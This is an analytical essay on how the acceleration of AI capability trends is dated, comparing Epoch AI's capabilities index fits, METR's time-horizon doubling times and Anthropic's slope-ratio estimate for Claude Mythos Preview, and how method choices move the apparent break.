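| Fit | Sum of squares | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 237 | 50.4 |
| Hinge at the best date, 8 April 2024 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Hinge at 12 September 2024 | 159 | 46.5 |
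| Two separate lines, split at 12 September 2024 | 133 | 46.3 |

Two separate lines split at o1's date fit slightly better than the best hinge. They rise 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them, the same size as the gap between the September 2026 lines. The December data therefore exclude o1 only if the analyst assumes there was no jump.

The data do not favour o1 either. The BIC values in the last two rows include no penalty for the date, on the grounds that OpenAI's release calendar supplied it. If the date is treated as the analyst's choice, made after seeing the scores, both values rise by 2.8, to about 49, and the April hinge again ranks ahead of them. The ranking therefore depends on whether 12 September 2024 was an outside fact or a choice, a question economists never settled about October 1973.

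Better data on the early models would help, because in the fit with two separate lines, about four fifths of the remaining misfit comes from the five models released before 2024. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023 because they are highly uncertain.

One of the 17 points also seems to have the wrong date. The December table gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and dates it to 24 May 2024. The September 2026 table lists two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from 24 September with 132.7. The high score probably belongs to the later version, which would not have set a record because o1-mini was already out. Replacing Gemini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves the best hinge only to about mid-May, but it gives the two separate lines a clearer advantage, with a sum of squares of 128 against 141.

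### GPT-4's long lead

The reply depends on the older trend being as slow as the September 2026 line makes it. That slowness comes largely from one model.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points in February 2024. Over the following year, the top score among non-reasoning models rose 11.1 points, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus to 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

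A straight line fitted through a flat year and a steep year has a slope of 6.4 points a year, which doesn't match the rate in either year. Refitting the nine models other than GPT-4 gives 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models then improve about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, instead of 2.2 times.

GPT-4's lead affects the date of the break as well as the rate. When a series is flat for a year and then climbs, a hinge tends to bend where the flat stretch ends. Here that was the spring of 2024, shortly before the date Epoch AI's search found. April 2024 may therefore be when OpenAI's competitors had caught up with GPT-4 and the record began to rise again, which would not require a new training method.

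Dropping GPT-4 does not show that nothing sped up, because the series then starts with Claude 3 Opus and loses the whole slow period along with the outlier. For a longer comparison that avoids GPT-4, the December data gives GPT-3.5 a score of 118.6 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus a score of 126.6 nearly two years later. The gain is about 4 points a year, much slower than any rate since.

The 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122. Depending on where the score falls in that range, the rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 points a year, and the upper end matches the rate for non-reasoning models in 2024. The index has too little good data from before GPT-4 to show what the normal pace was.

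The five months in which both reasoning and non-reasoning models were setting records offer a cleaner comparison. The best reasoning model led the best non-reasoning one by about 4 points in September 2024 and by 5 points at the end of February 2025. Over that period, the non-reasoning record rose at about 11.6 points a year and the reasoning record at about 13.1. These rates come from a handful of models and could easily be off by several points, but they suggest that reasoning models scored higher and that both kinds were improving quickly.

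If that is right, two changes happened in 2024. Ordinary models began to improve faster early in the year, or at least began to set records again, and reasoning models added a jump in the autumn. A search for one break can only give a single date for both changes.

### Sorting models by type

The September 2026 analysis avoids this difficulty by not estimating a date. Its faster line starts in September 2024 because the first model in the reasoning group came out that month. It would start there even if the overall frontier had sped up in April 2024 or not at all.

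The two lines also overlap for more than five months, because the old, non-reasoning trend runs until February 2025. A model released in December 2024 can therefore be on either line, whereas a break date would sort models only by when they were released.

The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is useful for forecasting the next reasoning model, and it can show that one kind of model is better than the other. But it compares different periods as well as different kinds of model. The non-reasoning line covers 2023 to early 2025, and the reasoning line covers late 2024 to mid-2026. If all models had improved at a smoothly increasing rate, the later group would have the steeper line whether or not it consisted of reasoning models.

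Epoch AI kept the sorting rule simple. Every model up to and including GPT-4.5 counts as non-reasoning, except for seven that it names:

- o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini, from OpenAI
- DeepSeek-R1
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, from Google
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic

Every model released after GPT-4.5 counts as a reasoning model. This rule makes little difference to the reasoning frontier, since the later record-setters all scored well above the rest. It affects the non-reasoning line more because it ends that series on 27 February 2025, although developers kept releasing models without long reasoning. One was Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which released a separate "Thinking" version in November 2025. Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025, whereas the non-reasoning line, extended to that month, would have reached only about 138.

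This rule groups models by whether they are reasoning models, not by how high they are on the chart, so it is much less circular than the Z-value rule for AlphaGo's era. The reasoning group includes weak models too, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 136.2.

The first reasoning models were not clearly above the old trend either. Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for the next non-reasoning record in mid-September 2024 runs from about 127 to 138, which includes both o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6). OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 17 December, and its score of 142.7 was the first to fall clearly outside the range. An analyst who dated the jump by the first clear departure from the trend would choose December.

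### What reinforcement learning should do to the trend

The proposed causal explanation for the September date is reinforcement learning. A developer gives a model many problems, and the model attempts each one several times. A program checks the final answers, and training then makes the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This works best when answers are easy to check reliably, as with mathematics problems that have a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests.

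Progress should then be faster in mathematics and programming than in fields where someone has to judge the answer. The three measures that sped up in the April 2026 report do draw heavily on those two subjects, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend much further. However, none of the four measures concentrates on work that is difficult to check. The explanation also predicts slower progress on such work, and nobody has tested that with these data.

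WeirdML V2 did not show the acceleration that a simple version of the explanation predicts for an automatically scored programming benchmark. Epoch AI points out that models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike the conditions recent training has focused on. That is plausible, but it narrows the prediction after the result was known. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration.

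Another thing the story should settle is whether to expect a jump or a change in slope. Learning to reason at length is a switch that a developer makes once, much as researchers once switched to GPUs, and a switch produces a level shift. Some developers have released an ordinary model and a reasoning model built from the same starting point, which allows a fairly direct estimate of its size:

| Ordinary model | ECI | Reasoning model | ECI | Difference |
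|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |

This is probably the best evidence in the ECI data that reasoning itself made a difference. It does not depend on record-setters, on GPT-4 or on any break date. The differences are also close to the 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's two lines. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's additional training took less than a fifth as much compute as the original training run. That additional training raised the score by roughly a year of progress at the older rate of 6.4 points a year.

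The pairs show no sign that the advantage grew during 2025, though three pairs from three companies are a small sample. A lasting change in slope needs a cause that keeps increasing. The cause usually proposed is the amount of reinforcement learning, which developers could raise very quickly at first because it was such a small part of total training compute. In the notes to its December data, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at about 10% of the original training compute for OpenAI's o3. For xAI's Grok 4, it assumes between 10% and 100%. It also assumes that the earlier Grok 3 used a tenth as much reinforcement learning as Grok 4, or between 1% and 10%.

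These estimates are loose, but they show why the fast phase should end. Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold, from 1% to 10%, adds only 9% to total training compute. Another tenfold increase, to 100%, adds about 80%, and a third would multiply the total by five and a half. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute, and if it caused the steeper slope, the slope should ease.

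Frontier growth had not slowed by mid-2026. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 (August 2025) and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Reinforcement learning may still have been growing fast enough to sustain the pace, its effects may take longer to level off, or other causes may have taken over. This explanation predicts a slowdown without a date, so steady growth up to June 2026 is not evidence against it, and a slowdown in any later year could count as evidence for it.

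### Changes that came at the same time

Epoch AI says in its April report that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clear-cut, because several related changes happened within the same few months: heavier use of reinforcement learning after the main training run, more computing power used for each answer, and models writing out their reasoning.

The effect of inference compute, the computing power used to produce answers, is hard to separate from the effect of training. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it replies, and each one takes computing power. The ECI scores models at the settings covered by Epoch AI's data, which often allow reasoning models a lot of thinking. The December table lists o1, o3 and GPT-5 at their "high" settings and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an allowance of 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) for thinking. Some of the jump therefore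 comes from using more computing power on each question.

Inference compute would also produce a different trend. A developer can increase a model's inference compute overnight, which gives a jump, but a steeper slope would require developers to keep increasing it year after year and users to keep paying for it. The ECI gives each model one score and does not adjust for cost. Plotting ECI against the cost of answering each benchmark could show how much of the rise remains at a constant cost.

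Developers were also training models on more ordinary data. Alibaba trained Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, on 7 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, on 18 trillion. It released the newer model on 19 September 2024, a week after o1-preview, and that model's ECI is 3.7 points higher than its predecessor's. Neither is a reasoning model, so o1's methods do not explain the gain. Labelling September 2024 as "o1" on a chart therefore attributes to o1 the effects of other changes that developers made around the same time.

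### Training dates and release dates

The ECI chart plots each model at its release date. OpenAI must have trained o1-preview and o1-mini before their release in September 2024, perhaps many months before. But that earlier training cannot explain a break in April, because it could not raise the public frontier until a model trained that way was released.

The April date fits only a broader explanation. Developers were probably already using more reinforcement learning to finish ordinary models, such as GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. In December, Epoch AI described an increasing focus on reinforcement learning at leading laboratories, which is consistent with this. But a gradual change of focus has no particular starting date, and it would fit a bend almost anywhere between the release of GPT-4 and the end of 2024. This explanation also undermines the split between reasoning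 and non-reasoning models, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both on the non-reasoning line.

The narrower explanation, that long reasoning is what matters, implies a jump on or after 12 September 2024, and the paired models indicate a size of about 6 points. It does not imply that growth should stay faster afterwards. The most useful evidence on lasting faster growth would be how much compute each leading laboratory used for reinforcement learning in each quarter from 2023 onwards, together with the release dates of the models that used it. The laboratories have these records, but Epoch AI could assemble only a rough percentage for a few models from outside, the earliest from 2025, after the bend that the data would need to explain.

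## Reasoning models and the faster doubling of METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both seemed to start rising faster in 2024. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three months among models released since January 2024.

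The faster trend begins in January 2024, which is just the start of a calendar year and eight months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Some of the models on that trend are not reasoning models. Both facts weaken the case for crediting reasoning models with the faster rate, as readers often do.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software:

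- 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names
- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take from about a minute to around 30 hours
- 7 research-engineering problems from a set called RE-Bench, each lasting eight hours

The procedure has five steps.

1. Pay skilled people to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Call this t.
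2. Have a model attempt each task about eight times, and let a program score the results.
3. Fit a curve to the model's chance of success, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(log₂ h − log₂ t))), by choosing the values of h and β that fit best.
4. Take h as the model's time horizon, because p is 50% when t equals h.
5. Plot the logarithm of h against the model's release date, and fit a straight line.

The horizon measures task difficulty. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not normally work for two hours.

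The value of β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, roughly a quarter as long. Halving the task length twice therefore raises the odds of success from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so β is ln 4 divided by 2, or about 0.7. Each halving roughly doubles the odds that this model completes the task.

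The curve resembles the one behind the ECI, but uses human time instead of an estimated difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that it is fitted without release dates. The method does not force horizons to grow exponentially, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that they have.

### Seven months, from thirteen models

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the time horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, because o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the trend line. The gap remained when they changed the method, such as by giving partial credit, but they called it "difficult to distinguish from noise".

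METR arrived at the seven-month doubling time partly because it did not trust a shorter window. It first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, without the SWAA tasks. The time horizon of those models doubled about every six months, but that of the 2024 models alone doubled about every three. Because only two of the models were from 2023, METR considered any extrapolation fragile. It wrote the SWAA tasks so that it could also measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed every task longer than a minute.

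Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the original nine models gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the six-year rate. So in March 2025, an analyst using nearly the same data could find either a steady trend or a much faster one, depending on whether the series began in 2023 or 2024.

### Three start dates

In January 2026 METR released a second version of its estimates, with 228 tasks. It published doubling times for three start dates, with 95% intervals for some of them:

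| Models released | Old suite | New suite | Doublings a year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 1.9 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 2.8 |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

These are three overlapping windows on one series, and all of them include the newest models. METR did not test for a break at the start of any window. If growth had sped up a little every year, each later start date would give a shorter doubling time even without a break.

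Calling 89 days the doubling time for reasoning models makes the problem worse, because the window from 2024 includes more than eight months of non-reasoning models. If long reasoning gave a one-off jump, as the paired models on the ECI suggest, the slope of a line fitted from before the jump to well after it will include the jump.

METR's published estimates allow a rough check. Taking only the first and last model of each stretch gives these doubling times:

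| Stretch | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 550 days | about 830 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 110 days | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 115 days | 113 days |

On the new suite, the horizon hardly changed for fourteen months, grew very fast over the next nine months, when o1 appeared, and then grew more slowly once the leading models were all reasoning models. This pattern is roughly consistent with either a jump or a recovery from GPT-4's long lead. The ECI has the same flat stretch.

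Doubling times calculated from two points are sensitive to error in either one. The interval for GPT-4o's time horizon on the new suite runs from 3 to 10 minutes, and if the true value is 10 minutes, the doubling time for the middle stretch rises to 111 days. But the last stretch barely depends on the suite, and it gives reasoning models a doubling time of about 113 days, which is well below 196 days but noticeably longer than the 89 days that readers often attribute to them.

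### The proposed dates

Epoch AI dated the speed-up in METR's series to October 2024, which fits the release of o1 well. It published this estimate in December 2025, so it used METR's old task suite.

An analyst on the forum LessWrong arrived at an earlier date by fitting a hinge to the record-setting models only. The bend beat a single straight line on BIC, the score that Epoch AI also used, and the faster trend began around February or March 2024. A reader with long experience of such fits predicted that the location of the bend would vary by months if some points were left out. The analyst then removed a random fifth of the models a few thousand times and refitted the hinge each time:

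| Percentile of the refitted break dates | Date |
|---|---|
| 5th | Start of 2023 |
| 25th | Late February 2024 |
| 50th | Late April 2024 |
| 75th | Early May 2024 |
| 95th | Around 11 May 2024 |

The range is sixteen months wide, but about the latest fifth of the dates in it fall within a few days of each other, just before OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The sharp upper limit probably reflects the position of that one data point more than knowledge of when progress sped up.

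Leaving out a fifth of the models also understates the uncertainty, because any two of the reduced samples share most of their models. For a smooth estimate such as an average, statisticians would double the spread. Doubling is only a rough guide for a break date, which can change abruptly, but it would move the upper limit only to about the end of May, more than three months before o1-preview was released.

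However, a hinge cannot include a jump, and if there was a jump, the hinge will put the bend too early, as with the ECI. Another reader suggested fitting one line to the models that reason at length and another to the rest. The analyst did this, adding models that had not set records, and took the result as good evidence that long reasoning was responsible. Like Epoch AI's September 2026 lines, these lines are fitted to models grouped by type, so they do not estimate a date.

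*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, fits a trend to METR's data, starting with o1-preview. Without the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, the doubling time is 4.2 months, or about 128 days. AISI did not compare this with the growth before o1, so its fit assumes the date of the trend break instead of testing it.

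AISI's line starts later than METR's line from 2024 but rises more slowly. Part of the difference comes from AISI's use of the 80% horizon and several newer models. But we would also expect a line that begins after the jump to rise more slowly, and AISI's doubling time of 128 days is fairly close to the 113 days in the table above.

AISI used the same starting point for its tests of hacking skills, where the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months after reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This stability supports the estimated rate since late 2024, but it doesn't show that the rate changed then. As recently as November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

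Lyptus Research also split its trend by calendar year in a study of AI's offensive hacking skills, finding a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR itself used a different start date in its November 2026 study of Anthropic, which compares recent progress with a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That baseline begins six months before o1-preview and includes both ordinary and reasoning models in the same period.

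The proposed dates for the break run from January to October 2024, and the differences come more from method than from disagreement about what the models can do. A hinge fitted to the record-setting models puts the break in the spring. A fit that starts with o1-preview puts it in September, and one that starts on 1 January puts it in January, because the analyst chose those starting points.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

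Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the hardest model to reconcile with dating the trend break to o1. It is on the faster trend, but Anthropic released it in June 2024, nearly three months before o1-preview, and it does not write out long reasoning before it answers.

Defenders of the reasoning explanation replied on LessWrong that Anthropic had probably already used reinforcement learning to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programming ability. People suspected this at the time because the model was much better at software than at other things, and its two 2024 versions kept up well with o1 on tasks like METR's. The ECI offers some support, since o1-preview leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by almost 6 points, and a model that is clearly behind in general but level on software may well have had special training in it.

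Under this reply, reinforcement learning could still be the cause of the faster trend, but o1 would no longer date its start. If the trend began when laboratories started training ordinary models this way, it could have started at any time in late 2023 or the first half of 2024, and no public release marks the change.

Another possible reply is that o1 was underrated in METR's tests. Kwa and colleagues ran o1-preview and o1 with different supporting software from the other models because they seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. That software can affect the results. When METR later moved its tests to a new platform, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks. If o1's real horizon was longer than measured, the jump in September 2024 was larger than the chart shows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was further behind, though nobody has measured by how much.

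The failed attempts give some idea of what had improved. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Reasoning mistakes made up about the same share of failures for GPT-4 and o1, but a much smaller share of o1's failures came from getting stuck repeating itself. A developer could reduce that kind of failure by training a model on long tasks with tools, whether or not it reasons at length. However, reasoning at length may be what lets a model notice that it is repeating itself. The comparison is also loose, because o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did.

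Kwa and colleagues also, in effect, tested the reinforcement-learning explanation, which predicts faster gains on tasks with clear answers. They rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points from early 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This evidence against the prediction is not very strong, because a program graded every task and none had a messiness score above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

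METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits the reinforcement-learning explanation better. But it shows only that models are weak at such work in 2026, and dating the break would require knowing how fast they improved at it before and after 2024.

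### How the task suite moves the bend

When METR changed its task suite, it also changed the shape of the trend. These are the METR estimates for six models, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
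| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the early estimates and raised the later ones, which makes the trend steeper. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, a span of 29 months, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old task suite and 5.9 times on the new one. The revision alone therefore shortens the doubling time over that period from 188 days to 148.

The new suite also removed most of the measured progress in 2023. On the old suite, GPT-4's horizon rose by more than half between March and November of that year, but on the new one it did not change. This makes 2024 look more like the start of a faster trend.

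METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and carried over their old estimates, so the series switches from the old test to the new one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lowering GPT-4's estimate while leaving GPT-3.5's unchanged makes the trend shallower before GPT-4 and steeper after it, which can produce a bend even if the real trend has none. METR noted that the combined series looks slightly less straight than the old one. OpenAI's compute chart had a similar problem, with a break exactly where two rounds of data collection met.

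METR attributes most of the revision to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. METR considers the new suite an improvement and is probably right. The 20% faster growth since 2023 is still partly a result of which tasks METR had ready to add.

The human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In the old suite, it had timed people on 6 of 14 such tasks. In a later note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors passed on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

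If the estimated times for long tasks are twice what they should be, the latest horizons could be one doubling too high. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles almost eight times between January 2024 and the release of Opus 4.5. Removing one of those doublings raises the doubling time to about 102 days. An error of that size would matter for forecasts, but the doubling time would still be much shorter than the seven months of the earlier trend.

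ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar result with a wider check that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks remains untested. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth has been faster than the chart shows.

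Nguyen and Fithian found a problem with METR's curve that bears directly on 2024. The curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI systems by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data. In their fit, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A slight improvement in a model can therefore move its time horizon through that range quickly. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

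The leading models crossed this easy range during 2024, going from a horizon of about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May to about 40 minutes with o1 in December. Steady progress in ability would have looked like a burst on METR's chart in those months, which is a good reason to distrust the 80-day doubling time for the middle period. But this doesn't explain the slow year before, when GPT-4 was already inside the easy range, or the 113-day doubling time afterwards, when the leading models were past it.

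### Whether the ECI confirms the date

The median date in the LessWrong analysis is within three weeks of 8 April 2024, the date Epoch AI's search found on the ECI, but the two dates may not be measurements of the same event.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the same measurement flaw could have produced both bends. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. On average, they separate weaker models from stronger ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. If the one curve shape that the ECI uses for all benchmarks does not fit the sharper ones, steady progress can look faster once they predominate.

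Lewis finds a similar seam in METR's suite, where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. A longer task is a chain of small steps, and a model has to get all of them right. If it completes 90% of single steps, it completes about 35% of ten-step tasks, and at 95%, about 60%. A gain of 5 percentage points on the short tasks becomes a gain of about 25 on the longer ones. The share of METR's tasks that the best model completes starts to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the SWAA tasks end.

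On this view, both charts bend because laboratories released reasoning models just as testers began to give models more reasoning tests. Lewis regards the case as far from conclusive, but it would explain why WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's April 2026 report, since a single programming benchmark would not be affected by a change in the mix of tests.

The older METR results suggest that the seam doesn't fully explain the faster doubling. When Kwa and colleagues used only HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, the horizon still doubled about every three months across the 2024 models, compared with about every six months across 2023 and 2024 together. This evidence is thin because it includes only two models from 2023, but the seam can't have caused a bend in data without SWAA tasks. The timing also doesn't fit. SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes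 in March 2023, so a bend caused by models outgrowing those tasks should have appeared around then, a year before the observed one.

Even if Lewis is wrong about the seam, the two charts are not independent. They plot many of the same models at the same release dates, and both draw heavily on programming. GPT-4's long lead would produce the same flat year and steep recovery in both. Their agreement is decent evidence that the models of late 2024 really were much better than those of 2023, since a quirk in one set of tests would be unlikely to appear in the other. It is weak evidence that the trend broke in any particular month, and it does not help decide whether the explanation is reasoning, reinforcement learning or the end of GPT-4's lead.

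### From five hours to a month

The choice of trend has large consequences for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues used a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, as their benchmark for the future. As an illustration with the January 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is almost exactly five doublings short of that. Counting from its release in November 2025:

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Date reached |
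|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

If the time horizon kept doubling every 113 days, as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the date would be June 2027. The original paper, which used a slower trend and an earlier starting point, put it between late 2028 and early 2031.

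The date depends more on the choice of trend than on the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's time horizon. The interval for that horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the model could be 3.8 to 5.9 doublings short. That range moves the date by about six months on the fast trend, while switching from the fast trend to the slow one moves it by almost a year and a half.

The estimates have changed since January. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and Lewis gives the later figure for Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Going from 12 hours to a working month requires 3.8 doublings, which would take two years on the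 slow trend and eleven months on the fast one. The last model METR added to this chart was Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, when METR also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November 2026 METR published a new version of the chart that adds tasks far longer than those in the earlier suite, Newsroom America reports. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The previous change of suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so anyone who dated a break on the older chart should refit it on the new one.

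A one-month horizon would also not mean that a model could do a month of somebody's job. All of the tasks in the earlier suites are self-contained, whereas most month-long work involves other people, as the note for METR points out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's records of its own research work to argue that the 80% horizon for that work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The records cover only four months at one company, but they come from work that people needed done, and they suggest that even the slow trend may be too fast for such work.

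## Claude Mythos Preview and breaks dated to the newest model

People argued over whether AlexNet, AlphaGo or o1 marked a trend break only after the charts had at least a year of data from after the event. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trend break in its own progress as it was happening, and nearly all the evidence came from one new model.

Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable than anything Anthropic had trained before, especially at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. In the *System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. The estimate mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress.

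### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. Anthropic uses the same S-shaped curves as Epoch AI and fits them to results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few models have results on both public and internal benchmarks, so the two sets of results are only weakly linked, and AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

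The slope ratio then takes four steps.

1. Score each model at every thinking and effort setting, and keep its highest score.
2. Keep only the Anthropic models that beat all earlier ones.
3. Place a break at one of the three models before the latest, and fit a line to each side.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one, and repeat for the other two breaks.

These are the results for the two most recent breaks, in AECI points a year:

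| Break placed at | Growth before | Growth after | Ratio | Frontier models after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | Mythos Preview |

Both breaks are weakly supported because few new models come after them (last column), two in one case and one in the other. Adding Opus 4.6 to the earlier line barely changes its slope (from 15.5 to 15.7), so Opus 4.6 must have been close to the old trend. The break with two new models is therefore hardly better supported than the other, and Mythos Preview makes the later line steep in both rows.

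### One new point and two unknowns

Suppose that a new model scores g points above the old line, Δ years after the break. If d is the size of a jump and c is the change in slope, then

g = d + c·Δ.

With one new model, this is a single equation with two unknowns, so a level shift and a slope change fit equally well.

Nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 4.7 with the numbers needed for this calculation. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6, so Δ is 0.167 years. Anthropic's models are still improving by 13.6 points a year if the whole gap is a jump, but by 48 points a year if it is all a change in slope. Forecasts for one year later would differ by 35 points between the two assumptions.

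A hinge fit assumes that there was no jump. If b is the old slope, the ratio of new slope to old is then

1 + g / (b·Δ),

or about 3.6 with these numbers. The time since the break is in the denominator, so a short gap between releases produces a high ratio. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been 2.4. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, only 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out. Had that version scored as high as the final one, and had Anthropic plotted it at that date, the ratio would have been above 11. None of these changes involves any difference in what the model could do.

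The score itself is also uncertain because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic refit the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got quite large error bars. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. The refits capture part of that uncertainty, but they don't measure how far a new model usually lands from the trend.

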